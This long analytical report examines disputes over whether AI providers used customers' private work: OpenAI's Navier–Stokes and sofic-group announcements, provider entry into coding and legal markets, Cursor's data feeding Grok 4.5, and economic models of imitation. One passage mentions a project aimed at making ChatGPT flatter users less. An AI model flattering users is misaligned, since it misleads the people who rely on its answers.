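They also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck told Alpöge in his first message that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on it, had started with easier problems and had used an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's published account largely supports this. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much mathematics. Both could be right, because managers can decide which problem gets 10,000 agents without understanding the proof. If a rumour had any effect,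 it would be on those decisions.

Buckmaster released a statement and three results just before midnight on September 7. OpenAI published its proof about 12 hours later. The company recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. The pair had published earlier than they wanted to, and Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

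### Which months do the denials cover?

Buckmaster has not accused OpenAI of taking his work. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote. OpenAI's answers have changed, and each covers something different.

In its post of September 8, the company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access. If he is right, the agents did not fetch the pair's drafts during those 88 hours, but he did not address what the model had learned beforehand.

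The next evening OpenAI went further and told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Counting back from September 9, that period began around July 9, so the statement covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the year.

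| Part of the pair's work | When | OpenAI's position on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, early results and early drafts | Before about July 9 | An effect is unlikely, but the company cannot rule it out |
| First blow-up with a smooth push (porous material) | Before mid-August; Buckmaster gives no exact date | "Impossible" only if the sessions fell after about July 9 |
| Euler proof, Lean check and write-up | August 15 to September 7 | "Impossible", for Buckmaster's Codex prompts |
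| Anything Alpöge typed into OpenAI's products | Throughout the project | An effect is unlikely, but the company cannot rule it out |

The later statement matters because the dates alone do not rule out that OpenAI trained the new model on the pair's data. Training began thirteen days after the pair had their Euler result and continued while the agents worked. Partway through, the company gave the agents a more fully trained version. Cursor's updates every few hours show that a provider can put recent user data into training quickly if it chooses to.

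OpenAI's sentence includes no reason for the two-month limit. The most likely explanation is that the company knows when it stopped collecting the user data that went into this model. If so, the denial is strong for July onwards, since it wouldn't depend on finding every copy of Buckmaster's text. That would also explain why the company didn't extend the denial to the spring. OpenAI may instead have answered only for the period in which the important progress happened.

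The porous-material result is the most important item in the table. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the general method, so OpenAI would have learned little from a draft that only followed it. A draft that showed how to make the push smooth would have been much more useful, even for a simpler equation. If the pair wrote such a draft before July, the categorical denial does not cover the most useful private material.

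The type of account the pair used could settle part of this. If they had used only business accounts, OpenAI could have said so on September 8 and would have had much less need for its caveat. According to TNW, the missing facts are which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs.

Anthropic's servers also held part of the work. The pair used Claude throughout, and Bubeck says they admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof. Nobody has accused Anthropic of exploiting this, and one of the two works there. But Anthropic also gains from famous proofs, and Alpöge had already used one of its models to disprove the well-known Jacobian conjecture. If Anthropic had set its own agents to work on Navier–Stokes that week, Buckmaster would have had the same questions for it. It is also harder to say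 where a personal collaboration ended and a company's research began if Bubeck is right about the internal models.

### How much does the resemblance prove?

Buckmaster is suspicious because of the choice of approach. Almost nobody else he knew of was working on forced blow-up, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would come up with that approach in a few days.

But the forced versions are part of the official problem, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version. Those agents could also read a stored copy of the web, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Forced blow-up was unfashionable among human specialists, who have to choose one approach and spend years on it, while a company with thousands of agents can pursue many approaches at once.

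The Euler results also favour OpenAI. Its agents found a blow-up without any external force, while the pair's result used a smooth force. OpenAI's result is stronger because zero force counts as a smooth force. The pair had not proved the unforced case, so OpenAI could not have copied the finished result from their drafts.

OpenAI's case is weaker for Navier–Stokes, the more important result. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and the company's post says that the proofs "differ significantly", citing the Euler results as its example. But Bubeck told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He denied that OpenAI had used their prompts or proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the same published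 work. That is enough to explain a similar method, so the similarity is weak evidence that anything leaked.

Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, was less careful than Buckmaster. He told Axios that all the labs read users' chats and copy their ideas every day. Smithsonian Magazine repeats the remark without evidence. On September 13, Popular AI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that nothing proved the pair's private work had trained the model.

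### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Thom's complaint concerns OpenAI's earlier announcement, on August 1, that its model Astra had settled ten open problems. One was whether every group is "sofic", which roughly means that rearrangements of a finite list of objects can approximate any finite part of the group as closely as one likes. Astra constructed the first example of a group that is not sofic.

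The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Thom co-authored the 2019 paper. At first he publicly praised the new proof as "creative and at the same time elementary".

For months, he and a colleague in Dresden had been using ChatGPT to discuss the same techniques and extensions of his work with Gábor Kun. Shortly after the announcement, he emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes this passage from his posts. Sellke's complete answer on this point was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not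 happen."

Thom did not pursue the matter further until he saw OpenAI's Navier–Stokes post, which distinguished direct access to user data from the possible effect of de-identified data on training. In August he had asked about access and training separately and received one flat denial. He now thinks Sellke's denial covered only access, and he calls the reply "plainly dishonest".

That verdict is harsher than the evidence supports. OpenAI's September admission was about a different model and different users, so Sellke's answer could be true of both access and training. But to know that it was true of training, he would have needed either a check of Thom's account or a date after which no user data entered Astra, and he mentioned neither.

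Thom switched off model training in his ChatGPT settings on June 29, after months of conversations and 33 days before the announcement, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that opting out does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for training. OpenAI has told Buckmaster that his last two months of Codex prompts could not have mattered, but it has given Thom no such period. Based on dates alone, Thom has a stronger reason than Buckmaster to ask whether his conversations mattered.

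He also argues that Astra used an unpopular approach, one that he and Kun had developed. Most specialists expected progress to come from the mathematics of quantum games instead. As with Navier–Stokes, Astra could have drawn the approach from published papers. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, examined the proof and found that it combined ideas already in the literature.

OpenAI said that all ten results together took only $2,000 worth of tokens. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra that Willison used for his estimate, this buys about 40 million output tokens, while the Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion. If the $2,000 includes failed attempts, one innocent explanation is less likely, namely that Astra found Thom's route after trying everything else. Either the 2019 paper or training on his chats could have led it there early, and the cost doesn't show which.

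Another complaint about the same announcement shows how much easier it is to defend published work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University found that Astra's result on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He could point to the earlier paper, and OpenAI said it would make small updates. Thom can likewise point to what he published in 2019, but he has no publication to point to for the extensions he discussed only with his colleague and ChatGPT.

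Thom does not claim to have proof. He wants OpenAI to disclose the datasets on which it bases its denial and to explain what it means by de-identified data. By September 10 the company had not responded publicly to his posts, and it did not promptly comment to The Verge, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026).

### What followed in September

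A few days later the news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, in which hundreds of outside contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and criticise the model's answers. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the report. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal data first but concedes that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

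The project's known aims include making ChatGPT flatter users less, and nothing connects it with either dispute. But it is an example of what happens to de-identified data. If Thom's conversations had been selected, a contractor could have read his mathematics without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI could still have truthfully said that nobody had searched for his account.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11 about AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Tao (2026), who signed it, posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration does not mention private chats or training data. The signatories object that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work, and say this raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism.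 They also say mathematicians normally develop an idea through talks, private discussions and careful writing, which takes time. Buckmaster and Alpöge lost some of that time, whether or not OpenAI used their data.

OpenAI's relations with mathematicians got worse that week. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised the company. Сизов expects researchers to become more secretive, because a lab that notices a promising path can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who found it. Keeping drafts out of chatbots would not have been enough to protect Buckmaster. He heard the rumour about himself from a colleague at his institute, who had heard it from an analyst in the UK.

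## Do AI providers enter their customers' markets?

AI providers do enter their customers' markets, and in software they have entered those of some of their best customers. People who complain about this often conflate three practices. A provider can enter a customer's market by launching a similar product. It can stop selling the customer access to its model. Or it can build its own product using what the customer disclosed, such as code, plans or corrections to the model's answers.

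Customers notice at once when a provider launches a rival product or cuts off their access, so both are well documented. A provider's use of what customers disclose happens internally, and the public record contains only one case that comes close. Cutting off a customer is poor evidence of such use, because a provider that wanted to learn from that customer's traffic would have a reason to keep serving them.

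### Coding first, then law, finance and design

Programmers wrote code with general-purpose models before the model developers sold dedicated coding tools, and firms such as Cursor, Windsurf and Replit built coding products on those models. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares, according to CB Insights figures that Brookings quotes. OpenAI has Codex, and in February 2026 it added Frontier, a platform where businesses build and supervise AI agents. Google has Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity.

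Anthropic moved into law and finance in February 2026, mainly with add-ons for Claude Cowork, its platform for office work. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software and services to professionals, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law and finance firms will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on. Anthropic has also launched products for design firms. The news site Semafor names the legal AI company Harvey and the design software company Figma as the main losers. So far, AI providers compete with companies that sell software to lawyers and designers, not with law firms and design studios.

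A provider can also enter a market by investing in one of its customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, and *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that buy its models. The same fund led an $8 million early investment in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in October 2023.

There is less evidence that AI providers have entered their customers' markets in drug discovery. Anthropic's biology lab does research that could lead to medicines, but its work on a DNA pattern in viral genomes is far from producing a drug for sale. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has owned a drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, since 2021. Gemini was not yet available then, so users' chats cannot explain the decision to enter the market.

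### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf made a coding agent that ran by default on a version of Claude that Windsurf had adapted. By April 2025 the company had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. On May 5 the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before either company had announced a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. Some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

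Anthropic first said that it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Ramzanali and Rajan see a second motive, since Anthropic was selling Claude Code to the same programmers. Anthropic surely had that motive, but later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a larger competitor of Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf was offering Claude again.

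Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic used Windsurf's code or its customers' prompts. The case documents market entry and a cut-off.

Anthropic has also cut off other companies. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used the model to test GPT-5 before GPT-5 launched. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products, and in both cases it was keeping its technology from a rival.

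### SpaceX buys Cursor

Developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). But in April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models. In June SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The purchase closed on August 14, and by the start of December SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build.

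Cursor says that more than 50,000 enterprises use its tools, including 64% of the Fortune 500. A software firm that vetted Cursor carefully in 2025 could find a year later that Cursor belonged to a developer of general-purpose models. The firm could not take back the code it had already sent.

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the date. It said this was because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk has acknowledged under oath that xAI trained Grok on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC. IDC adds that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, and that the withdrawal helps OpenAI's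 Codex by weakening a leading alternative.

Anthropic dropped Windsurf when a rival was about to buy it, but was still supplying Cursor in early September. IDC suspects that computing power explains the difference, because Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. If so, a customer's access to a model can depend on a deal between the model's provider and another company.

OpenAI feared that the owner of a coding tool could collect the model's outputs and train a competitor on them. The owner could just as easily collect what programmers put in, because a coding session contains both.

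### The closest case of using what customers disclosed

Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together and released it on July 8, 2026, five weeks before the purchase closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how users and AI agents worked with code and software tools. Cursor's earlier models specialized in coding, but Grok 4.5 is also meant for finance, legal work and data science, and SpaceXAI sells it directly as well as through Cursor. Material that programmers gave to a coding tool therefore helped build a general-purpose model for a second company.

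Cursor openly announced this use of what customers disclosed, but it falls short of what most people fear. Nobody has shown that Grok 4.5 reproduced a customer's unreleased feature, or that either company launched a product based on one. Cursor also hasn't specified what the trillions of tokens contained. As the blogger onyxdigital points out in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, they could include public code, private code, prompts or records of which suggestions users accepted. It is also unclear whether they included paying business customers' sessions.

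In *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, Cursor says it was permitted to train on sessions from users who had not switched on its Privacy Mode. If the same rule applied to Grok 4.5, these users had formally agreed to the training, but they may not have expected their sessions to be shared further. Cursor had shared some of them with Fireworks, an outside company that helped it train and run models, and an attacker later copied them from the shared storage. The breach exposed the sessions of fewer than 0.05% of users without Privacy Mode.

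According to a footnote in the Grok 4.5 announcement, an old copy of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's in-house coding test. Cursor could not tell how large the advantage was. A company that can accidentally train on its own code could do the same with a customer's, and the customer would have no test scores to reveal the mistake.

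In the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent called Grok Bot in August, Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Staff took it seriously enough to investigate internally, but the existence of an investigation does not establish that confidential data reached SpaceX.

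In July a security researcher found that an earlier SpaceXAI coding tool, also called Grok Build, was sending entire code repositories, far more than it needed, to storage that SpaceXAI controlled. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. Musk promised to delete everything. Axios noted that it was unclear whether anyone had looked at the code and how customers could check the deletion. The incident shows that SpaceXAI collected customers' code, which it would have to do before using it, but not that it used the code.

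| Provider and customer | Entered the customer's market | Cut the customer off | Used what the customer disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | Yes, with Claude Code | Yes, in 2025; Claude later returned | No documented use |
| Anthropic and Cursor | Yes, with Claude Code | Not as of early September 2026 | No documented use |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Yes, with Codex | Gave notice in August 2026 | No documented use |
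| Anthropic and makers of legal, financial and design software | Yes | No documented case | No documented use |
| SpaceXAI and users of the first Grok Build | No documented case | No documented case | Collected whole repositories; no documented use |
| Cursor with SpaceXAI, and Cursor's users | No documented copy of a user's product | No documented case | Yes, to train Grok 4.5 |

### Warnings from companies with something to sell

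The most prominent warnings came from chief executives in the summer of 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft wrote in July that companies using models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's are "paying twice", once in money and again in the knowledge that makes the models useful. He was most concerned about corrections, because an employee who corrects a model's mistake reveals some of the firm's know-how. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to companies and governments, said on television that businesses were "livid" with their AI suppliers and believed the suppliers would get their intellectual property.

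Both men compete with the companies they criticise. Microsoft sells the private cloud environments that Nadella recommends, and Palantir tells customers they can use any model through its platform without exposing their secrets (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are quietly mining*). According to *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026), Microsoft had also announced its own business models a week before Nadella published a similar essay in June. Microsoft's position is also odd because it has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

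Nadella was less protective of individuals. In a CNN interview in July, he suggested that consumers might reasonably exchange their data for a free service (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of*). That view offers little protection to an unaffiliated mathematician or a founder on a free plan.

Nadella and Karp could be right even if their warnings serve their own interests. Nadella's point about corrections describes a real practice, since Cursor trains its models on which suggestions programmers accept. But in Nolan's account, neither of them names a product that a provider built from business customers' data. Dinneen and Vagle argue that the danger is serious, but they also say it is unclear whether AI companies are doing this at all.

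In an article on this question in The Information, Aaron Holmes and Rocket Drew write that the chief executives of Microsoft, Palantir and Salesforce, all rivals of the AI providers, seem to think customers should worry. Salesforce sells business software and AI agents, so its chief executive, Marc Benioff, also gains if customers distrust the model developers. Holmes and Drew conclude that the real threat is subtler than the theft of corporate data. It has more to do with the high-level usage data that providers collect and a loophole through which customers voluntarily share their chats. A feedback button that submits a whole conversation would be one example.

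### What the providers answer

Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, gave the company's fullest reply at an investors' event in June 2026, when someone asked him why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called it a fair question, because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications. He then said that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor" and that Anthropic was not trying to replace markets.

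He was right about Cursor, which sold for $60 billion eighteen months after Claude Code appeared. The sale is decent evidence that customers can survive when a provider enters their market. It doesn't show whether the provider uses what customers disclose, since a company can prosper even if its secrets are used.

OpenAI and Anthropic also point to their business terms. Semafor replies that both companies have a credibility problem because they trained on the internet's content without asking permission. It adds that a ban on training would not stop providers from learning about customers through their engineers, who help large customers install the models and return knowing how a bank or a retailer operates. Consultants have always carried general experience from one client to the next, but consultancies do not usually own a product division that could act on it.

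### Why public information usually explains entry

Anyone following the software business in early 2025 could have worked out that a model developer should sell a coding tool. Programmers were already using the models for code. The press reported how fast the new coding companies were growing, and anyone could learn what their products did by buying a subscription. AI providers also employ many programmers, who know from their own work what coding tools lack.

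AI providers also have a financial reason to enter their customers' markets. Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton lawyer quoted by Brookings, argues that competition will drive down the price of models, so their developers need income from applications to pay for data centres. J.P. Morgan estimates that AI products must bring in another $650 billion a year for investors in AI infrastructure to earn a reasonable 10% return. A company under that pressure would look for large markets even if it had never read its customers' prompts.

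Dinneen and Vagle consider software, law and finance especially exposed, because what employees type in these industries reveals so much of what their firms sell. Anthropic entered those markets early. The overlap is weak evidence that access to customers' data guided its choice, because a provider without that access would probably have started in the same markets. Work in these industries consists largely of reading and writing text, which language models do well.

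Public information explains why a provider chose a market much better than it explains the details of its product. The growth of the coding market, for example, would not explain why a provider launched a tool with an unusual feature that one customer had been testing in private. Nobody has documented such a launch. Usage data could also influence when a provider enters a market and what it builds first, and customers would be unable to tell this influence from good timing.

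### Taking a share of the discovery

A provider could also profit from its customers' ideas by asking for a share. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and agreements based on intellectual property would give the company a share of the value created. She was describing how OpenAI might charge in future, not claiming rights to users' existing results.

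Dinneen and Vagle describe a related bargain, in which a business knowingly gives a provider its information in return for payment or a specialised model. Either arrangement would at least be open. A provider that earned a percentage of a drug company's new medicine would also have less reason to race the company to the same molecule. But to collect the percentage, the provider would have to know which discoveries its model had contributed to, and it could hardly learn that without looking more closely at the company's work.

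## When does it pay a provider to use what it sees?

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they know what it is. Once they have heard it, they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" of the market for information. It would disappear if inventors kept full property rights in an idea after describing it. Arrow doubted that any law could achieve this, because it is hard to say where one idea ends and a similar one begins, and because employees carry ideas from firm to firm.

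One result is that inventors keep quiet. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor whose idea is worth more with an investor's help. The investor can take whatever she reveals, so she reveals nothing, and both lose the extra value they could have shared. The paper cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, by Dushnitsky and Shaver, which found that many partnerships never formed and suggested that fear of imitation was one reason.

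An AI assistant changes the problem because its users disclose their ideas to get help, not to sell them. The chemist with the battery salt gets her help at once, so nobody owes her a payment. She also discloses far more than she would to an investor, since the assistant needs the details to be useful. And the provider doesn't have to judge the idea immediately, as Arrow's buyer does. If it stores her chats, it can wait until she reports that the salt works and use her results to value the idea.

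### A simple model of the provider's choice

Suppose a provider would gain an amount *V* by using a customer's idea. With probability *p*, people find out. The provider then loses *L* in custom and pays *D* in damages. On average, use pays when

*V* > *p*(*L* + *D*).

In this hypothetical example, the idea is worth $10 million to the provider, getting caught using it would cost the provider $300 million in lost business, and a court would award $100 million.

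| Chance of discovery | Average loss from discovery | Average result of using the idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $20 million | Loses $10 million |
| 2.5% | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | $4 million | Gains $6 million |

The idea and the penalties are the same in every row, so the chance of discovery determines whether using the idea is profitable. At a 1% chance, the combined penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the provider.

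Stephenson and colleagues derive a similar condition for companies that host secrets on protected hardware and might break into it. In their version, a company that gets caught also forfeits the gain. With a single host and a chance of discovery *p*, a secret is safe up to a value of *p*/(1 − *p*) times the penalty. At a 5% chance of discovery, forfeiting the gain raises the safe value in the invented example only slightly, from $20 million to about $21 million.

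*V* should include only what the provider gains beyond what it could have achieved without the customer. If its own researchers would have found the salt within a week, her chats save it at most a week. But a hint can be valuable even to a very capable company. A hint that saved nine-tenths of the computing in OpenAI's $15 million Navier–Stokes effort would be worth $13.5 million at public prices, not counting any prestige.

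Using a single *p* also treats customers and courts alike, although customers may leave on suspicion alone and a court needs evidence, which membership tests rarely supply. The chance of paying damages may therefore be much smaller than the chance of losing customers, and for most providers *L* is probably the main deterrent.

*L* varies by user. A large company can take a large contract elsewhere, and a prominent mathematician can attract press attention. A founder on a free plan pays nothing and has no audience, so the provider risks little by treating that founder badly.

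False suspicion weakens the deterrent further. Suppose even an innocent provider has a 3% chance of suffering the same losses, because its results happen to resemble a customer's work. Using the idea then raises the chance of punishment only from 3% to 5%. The extra average loss is 2% of $400 million, or $8 million, which is less than the $10 million gain. So when people constantly accuse AI companies with little evidence either way, those companies have less reason to behave well. Better evidence would help by catching more guilty providers and clearing more innocent ones.

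### A team can gain where the company loses

The model treats the provider as one decision-maker, but the people who could use an idea do not bear most of the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher would earn a $50,000 bonus for a discovery but lose $1 million in future pay if anyone traced it to a customer's chat. With a 1% chance of being caught, the researcher's expected loss is $10,000, leaving an average gain of $40,000. If the discovery is worth only $1 million to the company, the company loses $3 million on average.

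Arrow described the general problem in the same paper. A fire insurance policy weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires, and a manager who doesn't receive the full reward of a decision has less reason to make it well. An employee whose company would pay the damages is similarly insured. A provider's leaders can therefore sincerely say that misusing customers' work would be bad for business, but a team under pressure to beat a rival to a famous proof might do it anyway and would have reason not to tell them.

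### Absorption without a decision

In *Black Box Absorption*, Cao describes how a provider can absorb users' ideas even if nobody chooses to exploit them. To get help, a user has to turn half-formed know-how into explicit text, which takes almost no effort to copy. Routine retraining may then carry it into a model, where nobody can trace it back to the user. The provider also has what it needs to profit from an idea, such as computing power, engineers and a way to reach customers. Cao expects the value of ideas to shift from the people who have them to the companies that can carry them out, and expects people to become less willing to spell out their best ideas.

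If Cao is right, penalties would have little effect, because an engineer who assembles a training set does not weigh *V* against anything. The provider might gain a tiny amount from each of a million users, with almost no chance that any of them would notice. Remedies would have to change the process. Cao proposes that users be able to control what happens to each idea, trace where it went and share in the value if it improves the product.

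The argument is plausible but entirely conceptual. Cao measures no cases of absorption, doesn't estimate how often it happens, and presents the central claims as things that "may" or "could" occur. Experiments on memorisation suggest that a model keeps little from a text it sees once, so wholesale absorption of individual ideas is less likely than the term "absorption" implies. The argument mostly doesn't apply to business accounts. It is stronger for ideas that many users express in slightly different ways, but those ideas are less likely to be anyone's secret.

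### When is the help worth the risk to the user?

A user faces a similar calculation. Suppose an assistant would save a software firm $100,000 on a new feature, and the firm's head start with the feature is worth $5 million (both numbers are invented). Using the assistant pays if it raises the chance of losing the head start by less than 2 percentage points.

But avoiding the assistant is also risky, because the firm's rivals will be using one. If working without it would add three percentage points to the chance that a rival launches first, that costs the firm another $150,000 on average. The firm should now accept a risk of up to 5%. Cao calls this adoption pressure. The harm from refusing help is immediate and obvious, while the loss of an idea would come later and be hard to see. Each user may therefore be right to use the assistant even if users as a group end up giving away more than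 they would like.

No user knows how large the risk is, so many will guess and hold something back. Theoretical work on Amazon suggests that sellers might hide strong demand for a product so that Amazon does not start selling it (Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan, 2011). A researcher could similarly disguise the problem when asking about it, or avoid telling the assistant which suggestion worked. InternetUA reports that after the Navier–Stokes dispute, other mathematicians began to wonder whether their own use of Codex had fed into OpenAI's new models.

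Withholding part of an idea works better for someone selling it than for someone who needs help with it, because the part people most want help with is often the part they most want to protect. An inventor can show an investor the test results without revealing the recipe, but a mathematician stuck at the seventh step of a proof gets very little from an assistant that has seen only the first six.

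### What happened on older platforms

Amazon, Apple and Google have for years run marketplaces where they compete with businesses that depend on them, and economists have measured some of the effects. These studies cover finished products already on public sale, so they are better evidence about a platform's incentives than about unfinished work.

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. Amazon preferred products with higher prices, better sales and better reviews, and it tended to avoid products whose sellers had to answer many customer questions. This fits the model, since *V* is highest for products that are already popular and need little extra work.

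Zhu and Liu then matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it had not. Sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to drop a product after Amazon entered. Affected sellers also cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to unaffected sellers.

This study can't show that Amazon used its sellers' private data. Zhu and Liu think the pattern is more than coincidence, and they cite interviews with Amazon executives in support. But they collected their data, including sales ranks, prices and reviews, from Amazon's public pages, so an outside retailer could have picked much the same products. Regulators took up the question of whether Amazon used non-public data.

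Businesses also react to the possibility that a platform will enter their market. In *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) used the fact that Google often followed Apple to try to separate the effect of this threat from that of entry itself. In 31 cases, Apple launched a product that competed with iPhone apps. Google entered the same market in 84% of them, usually after Apple. When Apple launched its own flashlight, for example, developers of Android flashlight apps had good reason to expect Google to do the same.

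The researchers studied three such markets and compared threatened apps with similar ones from developers who were not threatened. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and put more work into other apps. They also raised the threatened apps' prices by 1.8%, apparently to make money while they could. Developers of popular apps, however, increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8%, perhaps hoping to compete with Google or to sell to it.

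An AI provider can change what its customers work on without using anything they disclose. A start-up developing a legal assistant may switch to another product, or rush its release, if it expects its model supplier to launch a legal assistant too.

The largest comparison, Leyden's *Sherlocking* (2026), examines 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple added an app or feature that competed with apps in its store, using similar Android apps as the control group. On average, the number of new competing apps fell by about 22%, while existing apps left at about the same rate as before. But many markets showed no effect, and in others the effects ran in opposite directions. Apps that differed from Apple's product gained in ratings and demand, while the closest competitors did not. Leyden measures the overall effect of Apple's entry, including the advantage of being built into every iPhone,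 so we can't tell how much access to developers' data contributed to the 22% fall.

### Would a ban on using the data help innovation?

*Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2025) shows that forbidding a platform from using its customers' data to compete with them can help or harm innovation, depending on the market.

In the model, an entrepreneur decides whether to pay for developing a product without knowing how well it will sell. If she launches it, the platform sees the demand and can pay to make a copy. If the platform copied everything, nobody would develop anything and it would lose its fees, so it announces a copying policy in advance. If it has full access to the data, its best policy is to copy every product with demand above some level and leave the rest alone.

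Under a ban, the platform can still copy, but it can't tell the hits from the failures. What happens next depends on how demand is distributed:

- In "experimental" markets, most products fail and a few are enormous successes. Entrepreneurs invest in the hope of a hit, and a platform with data takes exactly the hits. If the market is experimental enough, a ban makes copying so much less attractive that innovation rises.
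- In "incremental" markets, most products do moderately well. A platform with data copies the better ones and leaves the mediocre ones alone. Without data, it copies indiscriminately and hits products it would otherwise have spared, so innovation falls.

As an alternative, Madsen and Vellodi propose a "data patent", which gives the platform the data only after a fixed period. A long enough data patent always produces more innovation than a permanent ban. The platform has a reason to wait for the data instead of copying immediately without it, and the entrepreneur gets some years of profit first.

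Mathematics and drug discovery look like experimental markets, since most attempts fail and a few successes are worth a great deal. Routine software features look more incremental. The theory therefore gives some support to a ban on using researchers' material, and less to a ban that covers every customer.

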